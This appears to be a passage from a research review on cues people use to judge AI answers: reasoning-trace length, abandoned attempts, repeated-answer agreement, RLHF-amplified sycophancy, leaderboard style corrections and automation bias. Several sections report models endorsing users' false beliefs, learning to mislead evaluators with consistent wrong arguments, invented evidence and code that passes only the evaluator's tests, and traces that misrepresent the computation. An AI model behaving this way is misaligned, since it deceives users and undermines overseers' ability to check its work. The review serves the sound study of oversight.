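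### Longer traces are more often wrong

The longest reasoning traces tend to come with more wrong answers, so anyone who takes length as a sign of care will often be misled. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models 150 competition mathematics problems, three times each, and sorted each model's responses into tenths by length. The last column of the table gives a rough AUROC for how well shortness predicts a right answer, calculated from the accuracy of all ten groups.

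| Model | Right in the shortest tenth | Right in the ninth tenth | Right in the longest tenth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's traces | 84.4% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 0.63 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 0.60 |

Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% in the second-shortest tenth of its traces to 69% in the ninth, then recovered in the longest tenth, although Zhai and colleagues describe the relationship between length and accuracy as essentially flat. Overall, trace length separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better for Qwen3 than for QwQ. Because of the recovery, a reader who distrusted only Qwen3's longest traces would have picked the wrong group. The researchers also capped response length, so some of the other models' longest traces may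 have been wrong only because they ran out of space.

DeepSeek-R1 did best in the third and fourth tenths by length, rather than on its shortest traces. Its responses in those two groups averaged about 250 to 320 words and were right 93.3% of the time.

A newer paper, *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026), found a similar overall AUROC for length, averaging 0.686 across four sets of questions and three recent models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1). Several methods that read the model's internal probabilities did about as well, such as the average uncertainty over each next word (0.673). When Braun and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC for length fell to 0.524. This drop was inevitable because they had removed most of the differences in length. The other methods mostly kept their value, so they detect something that length does not.

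### Why length works better on some tasks

How well length predicts correctness varies widely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models and found AUROCs for length of 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The lowest of these values is barely better than chance (0.5).

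One reason is that response length varies more in open-ended mathematics, where a hard problem can require many more steps than an easy one. Another is guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the right letter, and nothing in its response will distinguish that lucky guess from a wrong one. Althoubi calculates the highest AUROC that any sign in the response could reach:

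K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

ceiling = K/a + ½ · (1 − K) · c/a

Here *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, and K is the share of questions the model answers correctly without guessing. Google's Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of a set of hard four-option science questions right. K is therefore (0.386 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.18, so about 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The best possible AUROC was 0.735, because even a perfect measure of whether the model guessed would rank lucky guesses no higher than wrong answers.

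On one set of mathematics problems, length distinguished correct from incorrect answers about equally well whether or not models reasoned first, with an average AUROC of 0.872 for those that did and 0.878 for those that didn't. The highest figure was for a model with no training in reasoning. This suggests that length mainly reflects how hard the problem was for the model. Althoubi contrasts these results with earlier work by Siddartha Devic and colleagues, who found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and attributed the difference to training. Their questions were mostly about knowledge or had multiple-choice answers, which may explain why the results differ.

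For every model, the AUROC of length was lower on the other four sets of questions than on that first set of mathematics problems, by between 0.079 and 0.220. In most of the eight models, it fell more than the AUROC of any other sign that Althoubi tested. A user who has learned to distrust long traces in mathematics may therefore gain little from doing the same in law or medicine, though none of these tests examined those fields separately.

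Users also have to know what counts as long for a particular model. In Zhai and colleagues' data, a response of about 2,500 words was in the ninth length decile for DeepSeek-R1, where 62% of answers were right, but in the sixth for Qwen3, where 76% were right. Someone who sees only one trace from an unfamiliar model can't tell whether it is long for that model.

In traces from one model, Qwen3-8B, words of doubt gave no information about correctness beyond what the length of the trace gave. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", and found that the count predicted correctness in mathematics with an AUROC of 0.807. After he removed the part of the count that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.474, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Longer traces contain more words of every kind, including these.

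### Abandoned attempts

All of the AUROCs above compare answers to different questions, so they mix the difficulty of the question with the quality of the trace. That is the right comparison for deciding which of a model's answers to doubt, but someone choosing between several answers to one question needs to know whether length still predicts correctness when difficulty is fixed.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer each of about 500 mathematics and science questions 16 times, and compared the traces for the same question. For most models, shorter traces and traces with a smaller share of text reviewing earlier steps were more often right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, did better in mathematics when it reviewed more. Some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces on easier questions.

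The researchers suspected that length was standing in for something else, namely attempts that the model began and then gave up. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark those that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps with that mark:

failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps

Suppose a trace has 20 steps. The model tries to factorise an equation in six of them, then abandons that approach and solves the problem another way in the remaining 14. The failed-step fraction is 6/20, or 0.30. A step counts as failed if the model abandoned it, even if it contained no mistake, and a trace with a wrong answer can have a fraction of zero.

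Answers were more often right when the fraction was lower. This held in all ten models, on both mathematics and science questions, which was not true of length or reviewing. Feng and colleagues then generated 64 answers to each of 30 competition problems and picked the one whose trace had the lowest fraction. The chosen answers were right about 5 to 13 percentage points more often than answers picked at random. Picking the shortest trace improved accuracy for most models but not for GPT oss 120B, an OpenAI model.

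An AI that can solve the problem might mark more steps as failed when it recognizes that the reasoning is leading to a wrong answer, much as GPT-4o's ratings of the trivia explanations may have reflected its knowledge of the answers. Feng and colleagues think Claude is unlikely to have done this, because they did not give it the answers and it was the weakest at mathematics of the models they compared. Its marks still helped to choose between answers from stronger models.

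Abandoned attempts may also cause some of the errors. The researchers took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off after an abandoned attempt, and had the model continue from there, once with the attempt left in and once with it removed. Removing the last abandoned attempt raised the share of right answers from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT oss 120B. Replacing the attempt with a short summary helped nearly as much. The researchers did not test removing an equally long stretch that the model had not abandoned. Since all of these traces had gone wrong somewhere, removing almost any late stretch might have helped a little.

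A full trace shows abandoned attempts, but none of these studies tested whether people use them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers rejected most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful, and 56% of those answers were wrong. They may have been reacting to traces full of false starts. If so, a tidy summary could remove one of the more useful cues in a trace. The summaries in that experiment had to be concise and cover only key events and outcomes. People's d′ was lower with summaries than with full traces, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

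### When repeated answers share a mistake

A user who can't judge a trace can ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Althoubi tested how reasoning affects this check. The two Qwen3 models in the study can answer with or without a trace, so the comparison involved the same model each time, and each answered every question eight times both ways. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, would match:

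C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers to a question, and n_a is how many of those were a particular answer *a*. If a model is wrong six times, outputting 12 four times and 15 twice, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47.

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five question sets. On one set of math problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. C was also higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons limited to questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so the increase isn't fully explained by reasoning models getting only harder questions wrong. Two matching answers from a reasoning model can therefore both be wrong more often than a user might expect.

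But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects largely offset each other, and agreement was only slightly less informative with reasoning. For the smaller model, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.952 without reasoning to 0.918 with it on the mathematics problems, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other sets. Agreement was still a much better cue than most, and far better than anything a reader is likely to get from tone.

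Trace length adds little once a user has several answers. Althoubi gave more weight to answers that looked more confident, judging by trace length and other signs, but none of the 280 combinations tested was significantly better than taking the most common answer. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' gains from picking short traces, because they compared their method with picking at random, which is much easier to beat than a majority vote.

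Training on reasoning traces can also make a model less likely to leave a question unanswered when it lacks the answer. In Zeng, Xuan and colleagues' *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained on reasoning traces left only 102 unanswered and was no more accurate. The models' stated confidence was also higher when their reasoning was shorter, which is the right direction, since long traces often end in a wrong answer.

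### Whether the trace reflects the computation

An overseer may also read a trace to learn how the model got its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps affected later ones. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B for simple school math problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They counted the removed sentence as having mattered if the later sentence's meaning changed. They then showed 80 people with degrees the original trace and asked which of four earlier sentences had mattered to a later one. As a hint, participants also saw the start of the regenerated sentence.

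People chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. They did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). Neither taking more time nor having a scientific background helped. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of questions, so readers often agreed on a wrong account of the trace.

One question suggests why the test was so hard. The problem asks how far James runs in a week, and the later sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would probably choose the earlier sentence that gives this distance, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model wrote something else next, whereas it could still find the distance in the problem if the sentence giving it was removed.

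The test therefore measures which sentence influences the model's next sentence, but the answer may not depend on that sentence. The results show that a trace that reads like an argument can work in ways its readers don't expect. They don't show that people who misread a trace also misjudge the answer, because the models solved all of these problems correctly.

Zhai and colleagues found further evidence that a trace can differ from the work behind an answer. They cut off correct traces early and made the model answer at once. In six of eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough to reach the correct answer for at least half of the traces. On competition problems, Qwen3 could still answer correctly without the last 91% of its steps, on average. GPT-4o mini, given the openings of the same traces, could do without only the last 31%. GPT-4o mini may simply be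 worse at mathematics, but the gap also suggests that Qwen3 could work out much of the solution without writing it down. In later steps, a model may be checking or repeating an answer it could already give.

Palod and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a trace doesn't always reflect what determined the answer. If models come to solve more hard problems without writing their reasoning down, trace length could also become a weaker cue. A short trace has tended to mean that the problem was easy for the model, but a model that leaves most of its reasoning unwritten could produce equally short traces for problems that are easy for it and for problems it gets wrong.

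## How cues distort the ratings used to train and compare models

Some people rate outputs to help developers train the next version of a model, and others vote on public leaderboards that rank models. If a confident tone misleads these raters, their errors can affect everyone who later uses the model.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Second, developers train a reward model, a program that scores any answer, so that its scores predict those choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

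P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Third, they train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A cue affects the first step. If raters prefer confident answers to equally accurate hesitant ones, the reward model predicts their choices better if it gives points for confidence. The language model can then score higher by sounding confident.

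Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small preference can grow along this path. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. In an idealised version of the third step, the trained model's probability of writing an answer y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y))

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that endorses a false belief to one that corrects it. This corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the original model endorses the belief in 30% of its answers, the trained model does so in 39% when β is 1 and in 76% when β is 5. If the original model never endorses the belief, neither does the trained model.

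Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score answers higher for endorsing a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers received a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

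### What selection does to quality and style

Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers is called best-of-N sampling, and it makes the cost of a cue easy to calculate. Suppose a rating depends on an answer's quality and its style:

rating = quality + b × style

Quality and style are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters weight style b times as much as quality. The highest of 16 draws from such a distribution averages 1.77, so picking the highest-rated of 16 answers raises quality by 1.77/√(1+b²) on average and style by b times that amount.

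| Weight on style (b) | Average rise in quality | Average rise in style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

Quality rises in every row, so picking by a biased rating is still better than picking at random. But when b is 2, selection achieves less than half the quality gain possible from the same 16 answers, and style improves twice as much as quality. A developer who looked only at ratings would see a large improvement.

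Selection also changes what style tells a reader. Take two answers that both have a rating of 3 when b is 1. If one has a style of 2, its quality must be 1, and if the other has a style of 1, its quality must be 2. Among answers with equal ratings, better style always means worse quality. The winners of many best-of-16 contests don't all have the same rating, but their ratings are similar enough for much of this effect to remain. If style and quality had a correlation of ρ before selection, their correlation among the winners when b is 1 is

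[V(1+ρ) − (1−ρ)] / [V(1+ρ) + (1−ρ)]

where V, about 0.295, is the variance of the highest of 16 standard normal draws. When ρ is 0, the correlation among the winners is −0.54. When ρ is 0.30, it is −0.29, so a cue that was a modest guide to quality before selection now points the wrong way.

Real cues will seldom reverse as neatly as in this calculation, because raters make random errors, which weaken the effect, and users see answers to questions of varying difficulty. A cue that reflects difficulty, such as the length of a reasoning trace in mathematics, could stay partly valid. Still, the calculation shows that a cue can lose its validity just because raters liked it, even if no one intends to deceive.

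### Which cues raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers scored outputs from 1 to 5 for quality, while another marked ten kinds of error in the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The error marks were unreliable too. To check them, Hosking and colleagues showed some raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their specific judgments.

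The researchers then told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and marked errors in a sample of the outputs to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in answers with complex language, but crowd workers' error marks did not reflect this.

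Assertiveness correlated with the quality score at 0.68. That alone doesn't prove that raters rewarded tone, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own marks is better evidence, though the researchers knew what they were testing. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weak, since it mostly compares one RLHF-trained model, Llama 2, with a different company's model.

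A second cue is agreement with the user. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, then tested which features predicted raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

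The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsement, because the correction gave no reasons and the endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

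### Newer evidence on agreement

Early measures of sycophancy often ignored the fact that agreeing with a user is fine when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI model judge both whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them, using three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF, which includes the data Sharma and colleagues used, contains choices by crowd workers. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries.

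The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable.

| Claims in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

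Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people who rate answers to their own prompts would reward agreement more, since they may share the mistake in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, but the three collections differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test the conjecture.

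Even a weak preference for agreeable answers can matter. The two answers were often equally agreeable, but when they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 60% in the earlier example, where hard training raised endorsement of a false belief from 30% to 76%. But the 59% includes both valid and invalid claims, and the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

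### Whether training makes errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how training a model on an imperfect reward affects evaluators. One small model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote Python programs. For the story questions, they tried a reward model built for that task and a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

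Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators' approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 in programming.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
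|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If accuracy did not change at all, these figures imply that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. In programming, approvals of wrong programs rose by about 14 per 100 outputs, while approvals of right ones stayed the same. This means evaluators became worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, because a greater tendency to approve would, by itself, have raised approvals of right programs too.

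The training removed signs that evaluators used to catch errors. Before this training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

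### Problems with the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the story experiment. They report in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could not have recognised the right answer.

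When they repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full access to the stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues told them the limit on the reward model's information was intentional, because evaluators with little time can't check a long text either, but their paper had not mentioned this.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but restored the missing-information problem, and accuracy stayed near chance. Because accuracy did not fall, they don't count this as reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while getting worse at the task. But rising reward with flat accuracy is close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported. The critique therefore shows that the result depends on whether the reward can track correctness, and that the published effects are probably larger than ordinary training would produce. It doesn't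 show that training is safe when raters can't check the answers.

The ICLR Blogposts critique did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The software had truncated about a third of the programming prompts, so the programming figures may be inflated too.

### How leaderboards correct for style

Leaderboards can't change what voters like, but they can estimate how much a cue contributed to a model's score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced such a correction for Chatbot Arena. It uses the same extended Bradley–Terry model as the analyses of citations on Search Arena and SciArena, but with features of style. For length, LMSYS adds γ · z to the difference between the two models' strengths, where z is a rescaled version of

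(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes it proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by about 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The statistical model estimates γ and all the AI models' strengths together from the votes, then ranks the AI models by strength alone.

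Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time, and its answers are always longer by one unit of z. Its log odds of winning are 0.405. If γ is 0.249, as LMSYS found, length accounts for 0.249 of that and the model's strength for the remaining 0.156. If both models' answers were the same length, it should win about 54% of the time.

When LMSYS adjusted its model rankings for response length and formatting, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had the largest effect. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type were all between 0.019 and 0.031.

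Zhao and colleagues compared length coefficients across several such sites. The last column below shows how likely the longer answer is to win an otherwise even contest when z is 1.

| Votes | Length coefficient (γ) | Chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena (researchers) | 0.141 | 53.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56.2% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 0.27 | 56.7% |
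| Search Arena, all questions | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Search Arena, simple factual questions | 0.156 | 53.9% |

The coefficients don't show which sites have the most biased voters, because they depend on the question as well as the voter. In the last row, from Miroyan and colleagues, length mattered only slightly more to ordinary users asking for a simple fact than it did to researchers. SciArena also removed formatting, and a unit of z may not mean the same difference in length on every site. Zhao and colleagues take SciArena's low figure as a sign that its votes are less biased and more reliable, but the kind of question its voters asked could also explain it.

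### What a length correction wrongly removes

Raters may prefer a longer answer because it contains more information. Under physicians' marking schemes, Google's AI Overviews lost far more accuracy points for omissions than for errors, so a fuller answer would often have been better. In a sample of SciArena votes, Zhao and colleagues found that answers by o3, the OpenAI model then ranked first, covered more of the relevant points and explained the cited papers in more detail.

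The length coefficient can't separate these benefits from a preference for long text. Suppose voters don't care about length, but a one-unit advantage in coverage adds 0.5 to the log odds of winning. If coverage and length have a 0.5 correlation, a regression on length alone will give length a coefficient of about 0.25, the same as Chatbot Arena's. Correcting for length would then lower the rank of models that write fuller answers relative to models that leave things out.

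LMSYS's own figures show some of the effect of length being attributed to lists in this way. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the model left out length and 0.031 when it included length. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality, for example when an answer shows its reasoning. It planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

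Any cue that the regression leaves out still affects a model's estimated strength. When Arena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, later added emojis and emotional tone to the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard from 2025 that also corrects for loading time, which voters notice even though it isn't part of the text. No leaderboard can list every cue, and some of the most important ones, such as unwarranted confidence, are hard to measure without knowing which answers are right.

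Some leaderboards replace voters with an AI judge, which can also favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer such a judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, though a closer match to human votes doesn't show that the ranking is more accurate. Since Chatbot Arena's voters also favour length, the AI judge had probably favoured it even more.

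### Taking cues out of the reward

Corrections can also be made to the reward models used in training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to remove them. The models also favoured the styles of particular language models, and their scores depended on the order of the answers. Adjusting the reward models after they were trained, using few labelled examples, reduced the simpler biases without making the scores worse overall, but it worked less well on others.

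Researchers can test whether a reward model responds to a cue by changing the cue and keeping the rest of the answer as similar as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an answer so that it touches on many topics without going into any of them, and then to make that vague version specific again at about the same length. If a reward model scores the vague version higher than the specific one, length can't be the reason.

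Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove which penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the earlier example, this penalty is 0.405, equal to the reward gap that the raters' preference created. They have not tested it in full training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. Developers would need a reliable way to detect endorsement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

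A correction for style can be too large as well as too small. In the best-of-16 example, if raters give style a weight of 2, subtracting 1 raises the gain in quality from 0.79 to 1.25, and subtracting the full 2 raises it to 1.77. Subtracting 3 leaves a weight of −1, so selection favours bad style and the gain falls back to 1.25.

AI raters can also be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had AI judges grade a small model's answers for them. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained to suppress them. With randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

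### Rewarding answers that are right

Where developers can check an answer, they can reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy rose, and the models' wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. Sharma and colleagues estimated the possible gain by choosing the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers picked by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred truthful answers but could choose only from what the model had written.

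A check that covers only part of the task can act as a cue. In the programming experiment, the full test set averaged 34 tests per problem, but the training reward used only two. Evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with passing those two tests and at only 0.49 with passing the full set. The reward matched the evaluators' judgments well, so it missed the same kinds of errors they did.

Many answers can't be checked automatically. A proof checker can confirm a proof, and hidden tests can catch a faulty program, but neither can score advice on how to treat a child's fever. Even when a checker confirms a final answer, it doesn't establish that the explanation is sound or that the citations support it. For those parts, developers still depend on raters, who may be judging by tone and length.

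## How cues change overseers' decisions, and what makes them check

Before judging whether an AI's answer is right, an overseer has to decide whether they know enough to judge it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how access to an AI's answer affects that decision. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, so the model was almost always wrong.

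In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In the fourth experiment, half of the 843 people also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
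| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2% versus 27.5%, pooled across the experiments). They must have given up some answers they would have got right alone. Results were similar in the fifth experiment, which displayed the advice automatically, as a search engine's AI summary does.

The money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and were right more often. But by a rough calculation from the table, people with AI would still have lost about 36 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

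The third experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of answers right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy on average. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9, but only 10% of answers were right. When money was at stake, AI raised average confidence from 37.7 to 73.5.

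Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that, and the payment rule made answering better than declining for anyone who thought they were more likely than not to be right, so their mistake was trusting the AI too much. The experiments also had no condition in which the advice was usually right, so they show how readily people accept AI answers but not whether people can tell good answers from bad ones. Three newer models that the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question.

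### Doctors given wrong advice

Professionals with relevant training also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

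Doctors who could see error-free recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations included errors. The second group saw errors in only three of its six cases, so the gap between the groups understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the other three cases, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

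The trial had no group without AI, so some of that drop may come from lacking good advice rather than being misled. It also had no untrained group, so while it shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, it doesn't show whether the training helped.

Expertise in the subject seems to help people catch wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%. Since the two groups did about equally well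 with correct suggestions, the experts were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more reluctant to accept advice. They were still wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

### What people question in real conversations

Participants in experiments are told to judge an answer, but ordinary users can move on without judging it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what users wrote next in two large collections of chatbot conversations, focusing on 368,644 replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. An AI model labelled each reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers.

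The answers seldom included a source that people could inspect. About 32% were flagged as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, although a small audit suggests that a third of these flags were wrong. Only 1.3% contained a web address.

The wording of an answer was only weakly related to what users did next. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher after answers with a hedge than after other answers (for example, 11 checks per 100 acceptances instead of 10), and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. Both ratios were over 20% higher when the chatbot suggested verifying something. Users checked and challenged answers with web addresses much more often, perhaps because sceptical users had already asked for sources.

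Biswas and Lin also tried to predict users' reactions. Predictions based on features of the answers had an average AUROC of 0.551, barely better than guessing. Predictions based on the topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation were slightly better, at 0.592. The association between hedges and users' reactions also varied by task. In technical help, hedges were associated with more checking and less challenging, perhaps because users took them as an invitation to work with the AI to find the fault.

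Users scrutinised answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Similarly, in Yazan and colleagues' experiment on warm chatbots, checking seemed to depend more on the person than on the answer.

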